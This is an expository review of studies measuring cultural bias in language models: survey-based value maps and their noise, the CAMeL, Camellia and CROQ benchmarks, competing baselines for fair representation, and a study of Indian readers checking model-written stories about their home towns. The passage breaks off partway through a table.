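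The researchers also tested whether a few cultural dimensions can predict the rest. They had models answer a different values survey for 65 countries, then grouped the countries using some or all of the survey's six dimensions. Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched those based on all six hardly better than chance. Survey data from people gave much the same result. This is a reason to be cautious about summarizing any culture with two numbers, whether the answers come from people or from a model.

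Role-play worked badly. When the models answered as people from the 15 countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from real people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt tuned on half the questions reduced this to 1.94. So another country's real answers would usually have been a better guide to Japan than those of a model answering as a Japanese person. Daryani and colleagues found much better accuracy in 2026, but they tested newer models and asked for the spread of opinion. A map position also averages several questions, so errors can cancel out.

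Leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others when questions forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four options without a midpoint. When they added "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between the 11 countries. They conclude that the ranking came largely from the format. But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o treats all lives equally, because a model could choose the safe option whenever it is available and still favour some countries when it isn't.

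### Separating noise from signal

In 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much of a model's answer is noise, using 12 models and the ten map questions. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over wordings) ÷ spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average. The first is the spread of answers when the same question was asked ten times with the same prompt. The second is the spread of answers across 30 descriptions of the respondent, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. The third is the spread of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

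The question about homosexuality, with its ten-point scale, gives a clear example.

| Measure | Yi-6B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over repeats | 1.95 | 0.48 |
| Spread over wordings | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| Spread between models | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 1.62 | 0.45 |

For Yi-6B, the ratio is (1.95 + 1.54) ÷ 2.16 = 1.62. If Yi-6B scores two points higher than another model, the difference could easily come from chance or wording. Qwen2.5-7B's noise is less than half the spread between models, so a two-point difference is more likely to be real.

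The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers. Larger models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while GPT-4o-mini's was above 1 on two. Answers about abortion were the least reliable overall.

The figure of 49 depends partly on the formula. Adding the two kinds of noise gives the highest reasonable estimate of the total. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. This lowers Yi-6B's ratio to 1.15 and GPT-4o-mini's ratio for national pride from 1.18 to 0.86, which is below the threshold.

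The choice of signal matters more, because Nguyen and Ahmad compare noise with differences between models rather than between countries. If all 12 models gave similar answers, even slight noise would produce a high ratio, though the models might still clearly differ from Jordanians. So the 42% is evidence against ranking models by their cultural positions, but much weaker evidence against saying that models as a group lean one way.

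A model's ratio can also be low when its answers are unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of 0.57 on the question about homosexuality, yet 25 of 29 alternative wordings produced a different answer from the first wording. The ratio stayed low because the models differed so much from one another on that question.

Changing only the prompt's tone caused the 2.4-unit shift in Mistral-7B's position mentioned earlier. The friendly prompts included phrases such as "We'd love to hear what you think", while the combative ones included an instruction to answer "directly and decisively". Both tones tended to push models towards self-expression and secular values. A researcher who tried only one tone could not detect the effect of tone.

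Some models couldn't be placed on the map because they refused to answer certain questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Such refusals remove some of the questions on which countries differ most.

### A robust lean without exact positions

Despite the noise, all ten models that could be placed fell in the self-expressive half of the map under the neutral prompts. GPT-4o was within half a unit of the earlier GPT position. Models from Chinese developers leaned the same way, which counts against the simple explanation that American models absorb American values. But every question was in English, and these models might answer differently in Chinese.

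"Western" describes this lean only loosely, because the ten models agreed on self-expression but ranged from −1.72 to 3.96 on the traditional–secular axis. A claim that a model is closer to Finland than to Sweden needs to report the range of positions the model takes under different wordings, and that range would be wide for many of these models.

More consistent answers would not show that a model holds the values it states. Nguyen and Ahmad make this point about their own ratio, which measures reliability, not construct validity. Several of the ten questions also assume that the respondent is human. GPT-4o has no nationality to be proud of and has never been asked to sign a petition, so its answers to those questions must be some form of role-play. Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions about happiness and health for a similar reason.

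People's answers to value surveys correlate with how they behave, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models. A model that always rates homosexuality 10 may have learned only that this is the least controversial survey answer, and the rating doesn't show how the model would portray a gay couple in a story.

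## Choosing between Arab and Western names and foods: CAMeL

A model can favour a culture in small choices, such as which dish it mentions, regardless of how it answers a survey. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) studies these choices in Arabic. The title refers to one kind of failure, in which models suggested alcohol when an Arabic sentence mentioned going for a drink after prayer. Most Arabic speakers would expect coffee or tea.

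The CAMeL benchmark tests for all three kinds of cultural bias. It measures a lean towards Western culture in sentence completion, stereotypes in stories, and an accuracy gap in two reading tasks. The results describe models from early 2024 at the latest, and many are much older.

### Lists of words and sentences from real posts

CAMeL uses a list of 20,368 culturally specific items, which it calls "entities", as a proxy for culture. They are people's names, dishes, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs. Many came from Wikidata, a public database. To find more, a program searched Arabic web pages for phrases such as "a sister named" and collected the next one or two words. Two students who speak Arabic as a first language removed the irrelevant words and sorted the rest into Arab (from the Arab countries) and Western (from Europe or North America). The students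 agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.93.

The 628 prompts are posts from the social network X, with a blank in place of the original entity. In 250 of them, the grounded prompts, the text points to an Arab setting, and only an Arab entity is supposed to fit. In one, the writer boasts of their Arab cooking and adds "today I made ___". The other 378 are neutral, such as a complaint that ___ tastes worse than anything else you could eat. They measure a model's cultural default. Naous and colleagues don't say what that default should be, since an Arabic speaker living abroad might prefer the local culture.

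### Computing the score

For each prompt, the researchers pair every Arab entity with every Western entity of the same type. The Cultural Bias Score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the Western entity the higher probability:

score = pairs in which P(Western) > P(Arab) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a model has to complete "today I made ___". Among Arab rice dishes, it gives kabsa a probability of 1.0%, maqluba 0.4% and mansaf 0.1%. Among Western dishes, it gives lasagne 0.5%, pancakes 0.2% and ravioli 0.05%.

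| Arab dish | Western dishes with a higher probability | Pairs the Western dish wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kabsa (1.0%) | None | 0 of 3 |
| Maqluba (0.4%) | Lasagne | 1 of 3 |
| Mansaf (0.1%) | Lasagne, pancakes | 2 of 3 |

The Western dish has the higher probability in three of the nine pairs, so the score is 33%. A model that always favoured Arab entities would score 0%, and one that chose at random would score about 50%. The score doesn't depend on the size of each difference, so it would still be 33% if lasagne rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. The real test used 50 entities from each side, or 2,500 pairs per prompt, and averaged the scores from five such samples.

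### Models that ignored the setting

The researchers scored 22 model versions. On the grounded prompts, where the ideal is close to 0%, their averages ranged from 46% to 63%.

| Model | Score with an Arab setting | Score with a neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (multilingual) | 63% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 (multilingual) | 62% | 61% |
| CAMeLBERT (Arabic only) | 57% | 60% |
| JAIS (Arabic and English) | 51% | 52% |
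| ARBERT (Arabic only) | 46% | 48% |

Naous and colleagues conclude that models prefer Western entities even in Arab contexts. This is a fair description of BLOOM and GPT-3.5, but eight of the 22 models scored below 50%, which means they favoured the Arab entity slightly more often than not. The more general failure is that the Arab context made almost no difference. No model's average was more than about 3 points lower on the grounded prompts than on the neutral ones, and GPT-3.5's was higher. This comparison is rough because the two sets contain different sentences.

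The averages also hide large differences between types of entity. With grounded prompts, the larger version of the multilingual model XLM-R favoured churches over mosques in 84% of pairs, but Western women's names over Arab ones in only 39%.

Adding a few Arab entities before the prompt as examples lowered most models' scores, while adding the label "[Arab]" had little effect. This suggests that some models could use a cultural cue if it was strong enough.

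To look for a cause, the researchers trained simple word-counting models on six collections of Arabic text and scored each for bias toward Western entities. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia scored highest, followed by the ones trained on international news and on general web pages. The models trained on local news and on posts from X scored lowest. Much of Arabic Wikipedia is about Western subjects, which may be why a model trained only on Arabic can still fail to favour Arab entities.

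### Stories, sentiment and name recognition

The other three experiments examine what models do with an entity someone else has chosen.

The researchers also asked models, including GPT-4 and JAIS-Chat, to write stories in Arabic about a character with a given name. They repeated this for every name on their lists and used an odds ratio to compare the adjectives in stories about characters with Western and Arab names. Suppose "poor" accounts for 10 of 1,010 adjectives in the Western-name stories and 30 of 1,030 in the Arab-name stories. The ratio is (10 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (30 ÷ 1,000) = 0.33, and a ratio below 1 means the word is more typical of the Arab-name stories.

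"Poor" and words for tradition were typical of the Arab stories across models. "Wealthy" was more typical of stories about Western men, but not of those about Western women. Many Arab characters were born into "a poor and modest family". A preference score can't detect this kind of stereotype because the prompt has already supplied the name. The researchers looked for stereotypes among the 50 adjectives at each end of the scale, so the method shows that such words exist there but not how common stereotyped stories are. Counting adjectives also can't reveal whether a story's details are wrong for the place, because judging that requires readers who know the place.

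In sentiment analysis, a model classifies a sentence as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers inserted Arab and then Western entities into the same sentences, a change that should not affect the answer. Overall accuracy hardly differed, but nearly all the models misclassified more of the Arab versions as negative than of the Western ones. A company that used such a model to sort restaurant reviews could therefore underrate Arab restaurants, even if the model's accuracy was similar for both groups.

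The accuracy gap was plainer in name recognition, where a model has to mark the people and places mentioned in a sentence. Most models did better with Western entities, by about 5 points of F1 for people's names and up to 20 for places. The sentences came from the grounded prompts, so some of the Western versions were odd, such as one about an Arab city called Chicago. This would probably make Western names harder to recognise, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

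### Place names that are also ordinary words

Two of the researchers, Naous and Xu (2025), later found that much of this gap comes from the Arabic language. For *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, they built a larger version, CAMeL-2, with 58,086 entities in both Arabic and English, and asked models to copy out the city, dish or name mentioned in a short text.

In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones. In English translations of the same texts, it found 99% of the Arab places and nearly 100% of the Western ones. It also found fewer Arab women's names than Western ones in Arabic (63% against 77%), and this gap disappeared in English too.

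Many Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words, and Arabic has no capital letters to mark them as names, as English does. The name of the dish maqluba also means "flipped", and one place name also means "proposed". Western names are easier to recognise because, when spelled in Arabic letters, they rarely mean anything else. On common Arab place names with a second meaning, even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy, while most models came close to 90% on those without one. Arab names can also be confused with words from other languages that use the Arabic script. The Moroccan town of Ouazzane, for example, is spelled like the Persian word for "weight".

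Models also did worst on names that their tokenizer stores as a single token, particularly if the name had a second meaning. The model then receives the same token for the name as for the ordinary word. This explains why accuracy fell for Arab entities that appear more than a million times in a large collection of web text. Accuracy was also low for rare names and highest for those in between.

The unequal errors still matter to someone whose town a program fails to recognise. But adding more text about Arab culture might not fix these errors, because the difficult names are already common.

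### Camellia: nine Asian languages

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu and four Indian languages. The benchmark has 19,530 entities and 2,173 passages, which native speakers selected from social media. The passages are again grounded or neutral, and a third set of longer passages is used for the copying task.

The researchers adapted the lists to each culture. They dropped clothing, because people in China and Japan now wear traditional dress mostly on special occasions. The sports clubs are cricket clubs for India and Pakistan and football clubs elsewhere. They also replaced the Korean, Chinese and Japanese first names from Wikidata, which were badly out of date.

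They tested four open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Aya Expanse 32B and Gemma 3 27B. With grounded prompts, most scores were between 30% and 40%, so the models favoured the local entity in most pairs. Scores were usually only slightly higher with neutral prompts, so the setting had little effect, as with CAMeL.

Scores ranged from about 5% for food in Chinese and Urdu to about 75% for authors in Japanese and Vietnamese. The author scores may reflect the lists more than the models. The Western list includes only authors whose names Wikidata gives in at least six of the nine languages, so they are internationally famous. The local lists had no such requirement, and the Vietnamese one has only 24 authors.

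Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the lowest scores in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Scores were worse in English, at 40% to 70%. Naous and Xu had found the opposite for Arab settings, where models usually adapted better in English, except with food and drink.

The copying task shows no general advantage for Western entities either. The table gives the share of entities that two of the models found when tested in each Asian language.

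| Language | Llama, local | Llama, Western | Qwen, local | Qwen, Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 95% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Japanese | 91% | 84% | 88% | 70% |
| Korean | 92% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Hindi | 95% | 85% | 70% | 67% |
| Vietnamese | 75% | 88% | 74% | 88% |
| Urdu | 75% | 80% | 68% | 73% |

The sentiment results also differ from those in Arabic. Llama and Gemma tended to rate sentences with Western entities as more negative, while Qwen often rated those with Asian entities as more positive, especially in the Indian languages. Whether models treat Western names better therefore depends on the language, the model and the task.

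### What an unbiased model would do with the blank

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, reviewed 90 prompt-based tests of social bias and could not tell how a good model was supposed to behave in 22% of them. One test asks a model to complete "People who came from ___ are pirates". A model that prefers Somalia to Austria may be repeating a stereotype or reflecting the fact that Austria has no coast. The score has no clear meaning unless the researchers say which answer they want. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) similarly criticises CAMeL-2 for giving examples of cultural bias but no concrete definition.

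CAMeL's grounded prompts largely meet this objection because they come with a stated ideal score of 0%. Chicago is a wrong answer to "the Arab city of ___", for example. The ideal is less convincing for other prompts, since someone proud of their Arab cooking could still make lasagne, and some Arab women are called Christine. Naous and colleagues give no human score, so it is unclear how close to 0% a sensible reader would come.

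Pairing grounded and neutral prompts also helps control for word frequency. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that raw probabilities favour words that are common everywhere. A rare dish will have a low probability with both kinds of prompt, so the difference between the two scores is better evidence of how the model responds to the setting than either score alone. If a model scored 60% on neutral prompts and 10% on grounded ones, it would clearly be adapting to the setting. But the pairing can't explain the neutral score of 60%, which could reflect a Western default or simply better-known words in the Western list.

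Some choices unrelated to culture change the score as much as the setting does. Arabic writers can usually leave out the pronoun "I". When the researchers removed it from the neutral prompts, BLOOM's score fell by 3.9 points and the score of mT5, another multilingual model, rose by 2.6.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark combines the probabilities of the tokens in a word. CAMeL averages them, while Camellia multiplies them. Suppose one dish is a single token with a probability of 1%, and another is two tokens with probabilities of 2% and 50%. Multiplying gives both dishes 1%. Averaging gives the second dish 26%, because its ending is easy to predict once the model has its beginning. CAMeL's method therefore tends to favour words that split into predictable pieces, which may not be equally common on the Arab and Western lists. Because the methods differ, scores from the two benchmarks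 aren't directly comparable.

### What the lists decide in advance

CAMeL uses a list of entities labelled Arab or Western before any model is tested. It labels mosques Arab and churches Western, although millions of Arabs are Christians. It also labels traditional garments such as the jellabiya Arab and hoodies Western. A model that describes a student in Cairo wearing a hoodie would look Western by this measure, even though the description would be accurate.

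The lists also group all Arab countries together, so a model that suggested an Iraqi dish for a Moroccan wedding would be scored as fully adapted to the setting. Naous and colleagues acknowledge this and leave finer distinctions to later work. Roughly 9,500 of the 11,436 Western cities are in North America, so "Western" here mostly means American or Canadian.

### From probabilities to finished text

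A preference score covers many words that a model would never write. The invented model above scored 33%, but kabsa was its most likely dish. If it always wrote its most likely word, it would write kabsa every time, and readers would see no preference for Western food. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that 68% of the tests they reviewed examined only the underlying model, not any particular use of it. They knew of no study showing a clear link between such scores and the text that people eventually read. CAMeL includes stories and two practical tasks, but Naous and colleagues don't report whether the models with the highest preference scores also did worst on them.

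The score also cannot be computed for many of the models people use. The researchers could not compute it for GPT-4 because OpenAI's service did not provide the probability of an arbitrary word. Camellia covers only open models.

The alternative is to let a model finish the sentence and then classify the result. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* did this with GPT-4o and CAMeL's 378 neutral prompts. GPT-5, as the judge, found no cultural lean in 327 of the answers, a Middle Eastern lean in 33 and a Western lean in 17. That looks much less Western than GPT-3.5's score of 61% on the same prompts. But both the model and the measure were different, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4o was less biased or whether less of the bias appears in finished answers.

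## Questions that name no country: CROQ

A model can complete a sentence without showing any cultural lean, as GPT-4o mostly did with CAMeL's neutral prompts. CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions) makes this harder because its prompts ask about some aspect of culture and instruct the model to choose the place. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) used it to measure the cultural defaults of eight models. They didn't score accuracy, so a false statement about Japan counts the same as a true one.

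### How CROQ finds the country

The benchmark has 1,320 questions, 20 on each of 66 topics. The topics belong to 11 subjects, including food, the arts, politics and the economy. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers removed repeats and any that mentioned a place. They then machine-translated the set into 23 other languages and corrected the translations, which gave 31,680 questions in total. One question is what values shape family life "in region/place", followed by the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place."

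GPT-4o mini lists up to five countries that each answer refers to. It is instructed not to guess from stereotypes, so it should list nothing for an answer that describes a tea ceremony without saying where. The researchers checked 264 of its outputs in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque and found 98% of them correct. They didn't check the other 20 languages.

### Japan and the United States

Models mostly chose a country where the prompt's language is official, such as Greece for a question in Greek. Mentions of these "own" countries equalled 43% to 78% of the number of answers, depending on the model. The last two columns of the table exclude them, for example Japan for questions in Japanese and the United States for questions in English.

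| Model | Own-country mentions, as a share of answers | Other mentions of Japan | Other mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
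| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

Japan was the most mentioned country in five models and the United States in two, and they tied in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's title overstates the result, since Command R mentioned the United States more than twice as often as Japan. All eight models are also much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

Leaving out own countries also favours Japan in the totals, because it excludes mentions of the United States in English but still counts the 2,893 English mentions of Japan, more than a fifth of Japan's total. In the 22 languages where neither is an own country, Japan has 10,368 mentions and the United States 8,782, but Japan leads in only 11 of the 22. Most of that difference comes from Chinese and Russian. Without those two languages, Japan has 6,881 mentions and the United States 6,665.

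The English answers are better evidence of a lean towards Japan. The two countries compete directly in those answers, and Japan leads by 2,893 mentions to 2,028. A preference for countries where the prompt's language is spoken would have produced the opposite result.

Which countries the models mention most also depends on the subject. Across all languages, the United States ranked ahead of Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history. South Korea, which models rarely mentioned on other subjects, ranked third on media and entertainment.

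Models named a wider range of countries in languages with more text online. On average, a model named 157 different countries or regions in English but only 38 in Amharic. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between the number of countries or regions named and a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

### When the lean appears in training

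Developers first train a base model to continue text, then tune it to follow instructions. The researchers compared eight base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families with their tuned versions, in English only. They report that tuning sharply increased mentions of both Japan and the United States, but it also increased the number of usable answers. On average, the base models failed to give a usable country for 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the tuned models. Per 100 questions with a usable answer, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26, but mentions of the United States fell slightly, from 28 to 26.

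The answers also became more concentrated, as measured by normalised entropy, which is 1 when mentions are spread evenly over countries and 0 when they all go to one country. Entropy fell in seven of the eight pairs, from an average of 0.73 to 0.65, although the tuned models named more countries in total.

The OLMo models show more precisely when the change happens, because their developers also release a version from the middle of tuning, after supervised fine-tuning (training on example prompts paired with good answers). The table gives mentions per 100 questions with a usable answer, calculated from the paper's counts.

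| Model | Country | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Japan | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| OLMo 3 7B | United States | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| OLMo 2 7B | United States | 8 | 49 | 45 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 32B | United States | 19 | 30 | 29 |

The largest shifts came with supervised fine-tuning, but they didn't all favour the same country. OLMo 3 moved towards Japan and away from the United States, while the small OLMo 2 moved mainly towards the United States. This suggests that the direction of the shift depends on the particular example answers used in fine-tuning, though the researchers didn't examine them.

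The researchers also gave the base models a different prompt, which contained two sample answers, each about a named country. They discarded any reply that repeated one of those countries. Three of the tuned OLMo models still leaned towards Japan and the United States when given the same prompt, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole change.

### Tests that find a Western default

Earlier work had mostly found that models default to Western culture. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B complete English sentences such as "For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 100 completions on each of eight topics with no nationality in the prompt, and another 100 for each of 110 nationalities. They then checked which countries' dishes, instruments and clothes also appeared when the prompt gave no nationality. For GPT-4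 and Mistral 7B, the overlap was highest with West European, English-speaking and Nordic countries.

This kind of default means that the model's answer fits a country, whether or not it names one. A common item can fit many countries at once. Mistral 7B associated swimming with 46 nationalities, so a neighbour who swims would count towards all of them.

The same study found that when GPT-4 described the clothes of neighbours from African-Islamic countries and much of Asia, nearly every answer contained either "traditional" or the name of the culture. The figure combines the two, so "a Moroccan kaftan" would count as much as "traditional dress". Models also explained some items in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)", mainly for Eastern European, Middle Eastern and African countries. An Algerian reader wouldn't need that explanation. CROQ can't detect this kind of bias, because it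 records which country an answer is about but not how the answer describes that country.

More recent results are mixed. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom. They collected 20 for each concept with no country named, and 20 more for each of five countries. A second model turned each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the researchers could measure how far apart the sets were.

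When the question named no country, the metaphors were closer to the American set in six of the 20 comparisons and closer to another country's set in two. The other 12 comparisons were inconclusive. For time, the metaphors were closer to the American set than to the Indian or Brazilian ones. For death, they were closer to the American set than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones, and for freedom they were closer to the American set than to the Indian one. However, they were closer to the Japanese set than to the American one for success, and closer to the Brazilian set than to the American one for freedom. These two exceptions are weak evidence, because about one result of that strength would be expected by chance among 20 tests. For family, there was no significant difference.

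The result for death may also have another cause. Of the 20 Indian metaphors, 17 described a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside, and most of the Chinese ones described a leaf returning to its roots. A set that repeats one distinctive image will be far from almost any varied set, so the default could be closer to the American metaphors simply because neither set relied on a single image.

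### Why the defaults differ

Gemma 2 9B had different default countries in two studies, which is the clearest sign that the method matters. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the model creative-writing prompts with no cultural cue, then compared its internal activity on each text with its activity on statements about 22 countries. The closest match was the United States for 33% of the texts and the United Kingdom for 27%. In CROQ's English questions, the same model mentioned Japan 269 times, the United States 217 times and the United Kingdom only 69 times.

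Khanuja and colleagues matched every text to the nearest country, even if it could have been set anywhere, whereas CROQ's judge would have listed no country for such a text.

The prompts also call for different kinds of answer. "Choose yourself the place" calls for an example, and someone in London who had to pick a country with interesting funeral customs might well choose Japan over England. A sentence about an unnamed neighbour calls for something ordinary. A model could treat Western life as ordinary and still choose Japan most often as an example of a culture, in which case the studies don't contradict each other. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same models both kinds of prompt in the same languages.

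Results on advice are consistent with this. When Arif and colleagues described a situation without naming the country, three models' written advice matched the norms of English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. When the models chose between two actions instead, the gap ranged from −1 to 11 points. Naming the country in the prompt reduced the gap in written advice to between 6 and 7 points.

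Factual questions also reveal an American default, but less so on cultural topics. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" in 12 languages without naming a country. Some American answers are also correct elsewhere. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States, for example, so "21" in reply to an Indonesian question proves nothing. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of such matches in the answer key:

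US bias = share of replies containing the American answer − share of local answers that are the same as the American one

Across the 11 languages other than English, the average was 24 percentage points (50% − 26%). For leisure and culture, it was only 7 points.

The formula is flawed because a reply can list answers for several countries. For example, a model answered a Korean question about dialling codes with those of South Korea, the United States and Japan. That reply counts as containing the American answer, but the expected share assumes one answer per country. Instruction tuning raised the measured bias, and the rise had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of answers that models listed. More seriously, the American answer replaced the local one in 6.5% of replies, as when a model answered a French question about the signing of "the constitution" with the date of the American one.

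### What an unbiased answer would look like

It is hard to say what share of the answers Japan should get. Each country could get an equal share, or a share proportional to its population, or the model could try to match the culture of the person asking.

Suppose a model answers 100 English questions, can choose from only four countries, and picks each country 25 times. The last column assumes an invented group of users.

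| Country | Model's answers | Equal shares | Shares by population | Where the users live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 25 | 25 | 76 | 40 |
| United States | 25 | 25 | 18 | 45 |
| Japan | 25 | 25 | 6 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 25 | 25 | 0 | 10 |

The model is perfectly fair by the first standard. By the second, population, it badly underrepresents India, and New Zealand should hardly appear. By the third, it mentions Japan five times as often as it should. A model could even get the totals right and still fail the third standard, if it gave Indian users the American answers and American users the Indian ones.

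The same thing happens with CROQ's real results. In English, India received about 7 mentions per 100 answers. That is more than ten times an equal share among the world's countries, but well under half of India's share of the world's population, about 18%. Japan received 27 mentions per 100 answers, which is far above both baselines and probably above the third, since few people who write to a model in English are Japanese. The English answers therefore lean towards Japan whichever baseline is used, but whether they lean towards India or away from it depends on the baseline.

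Equal shares are simple to calculate, but they depend on which places the researcher lists. Khanuja and colleagues compare their results with an even split over 22 places, including England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as separate entries. A model that met this standard would give British culture three times the share of Indian culture.

Weighting countries by population treats people equally instead of countries, but small cultures almost disappear. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that when several countries share a language, models favour the larger ones, which they describe as the erasure of smaller nations. Their baseline gives each country's answers equal weight. In their data, though, a country with ten times the population scored only 0.19 higher on a scale where 1 means fair representation. Measured against population shares, the same figures could mean that models over-represent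 small countries.

Matching the user makes the most sense for practical advice. By this standard, the own-country answers in CROQ are mostly a success, although Fernandez de Landa and colleagues call them a bias. Someone who asks in Greek about daily meals probably wants to hear about Greece. But language is often a poor guide to the user's country. In CROQ's Spanish answers, Mexico accounted for about 41% of own-country mentions, which doesn't help a user in Bolivia.

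Other clues can narrow the guess. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) uses conversations that hint at the user's background, for instance through a local name. In these conversations, models can work out the background but often fail to use it. Acting on such clues can also go wrong, because a person with a Japanese name may live in Brazil and want a Brazilian answer. When the answer matters, as with an emergency number, asking where the user is would be safer than any of the three standards.

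### Detail, variety and specificity

A count of countries gives little information about what a model writes once it has chosen one. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in texts of about 50 words on subjects such as dinner, clothes and books. They tested seven models in 13 languages and collected 500 texts for each prompt. GPT-4o mini identified the relevant items, and a program linked them to Wikidata entries, which often list a country of origin.

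The paper illustrates the measures with stories about an American reading a favourite book. Three English stories mention *To Kill a Mockingbird* twice and *The Great Gatsby* once. Three German stories mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*.

- **Detail** is the share of items that are specific. Both sets score 1 because every item is a title, while a vague mention of "science fiction" would lower the score.
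- **Diversity** is the number of different items, which is two in English and three in German.
- **Specificity** is the share of items that come from the country in the prompt. The English set scores 1 and the German set 0.67, because *The Hobbit* is British.

No single measure is enough. With English prompts about American readers, a model used *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 stories. Those stories are detailed and American, but they have almost no variety. Measuring specificity can also penalise realistic stories, since plenty of Americans read *The Hobbit*, a British novel. None of the measures tests whether a story's details are right for the place.

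When the English prompt named no country, about 4% of the items in a Llama 3 model's texts came from Italy and only 0.4% from the United States. About 95% came from none of the 19 countries and regions in the study. By this measure, the model defaults to neither Japanese nor American culture, and its small lean towards Italy may only reflect foods such as pasta that people eat in many countries.

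### What people consider important about their own culture

Another possible baseline is what people say about their own culture. MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, used a survey that asked people in nine countries what they considered most important about their culture. A model sorted the replies into categories such as cuisine, customs and architecture. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku describe each country 425 times and compared how often each category came up in the descriptions and in the survey replies. These prompts name the country, so the study tests how models portray a given culture, not which culture they default to when no country is named.

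Buildings and other physical places made up 45% of what people mentioned, customs 14% and food 7%. The models weighted the categories much more evenly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched local priorities less well the more a country's culture differed from the United States', while Gemini showed no such trend. The three models also made nearly the same errors, with correlations of about 0.97. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues interpret this as a shared training bias that makes models describe a country as a tourist would see it.

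A simpler explanation is that people and models answered different questions. One Italian's whole reply was "Colosseum, Vesuvius", while the models were often asked for everything they knew about a country. A long, encyclopedic answer touches on nearly every category. If it mentioned all 11, each would get about 9% of the total, whatever the country. The error for Japanese architecture would then be 9% minus the 56% that Japanese respondents gave it, for all three models. The models' errors would have correlations close to 1 even if the only bias they shared was towards long answers. The survey may also have encouraged people to name buildings by beginning with a question about "cultural artifacts". It would be fairer to ask the models the survey question and limit their answers to a few words.

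## Stories checked by people from the place: TALES

CROQ records which country a model writes about, but not whether its writing is accurate. To check accuracy, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, had people across India read stories set in their own home towns and mark whatever seemed wrong. The prompts name the place, so the study measures how models portray a given culture. It also compares languages and town sizes. It tests six models from 2024 and 2025.

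### Seven kinds of fault

The researchers showed English stories by GPT-4 to 24 people at an Indian academic institution, nine of them in focus groups of three and 15 working alone. The stories were about festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life in the readers' own parts of India. The readers highlighted anything that struck them as wrong and explained why. The researchers had no list of errors beforehand, so they sorted the comments into seven categories of what they call misrepresentation.

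| Kind of fault | In the story | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, a Maharashtrian ornament | Only the bride and groom wear one |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for a wedding | A whole city wouldn't celebrate one couple |
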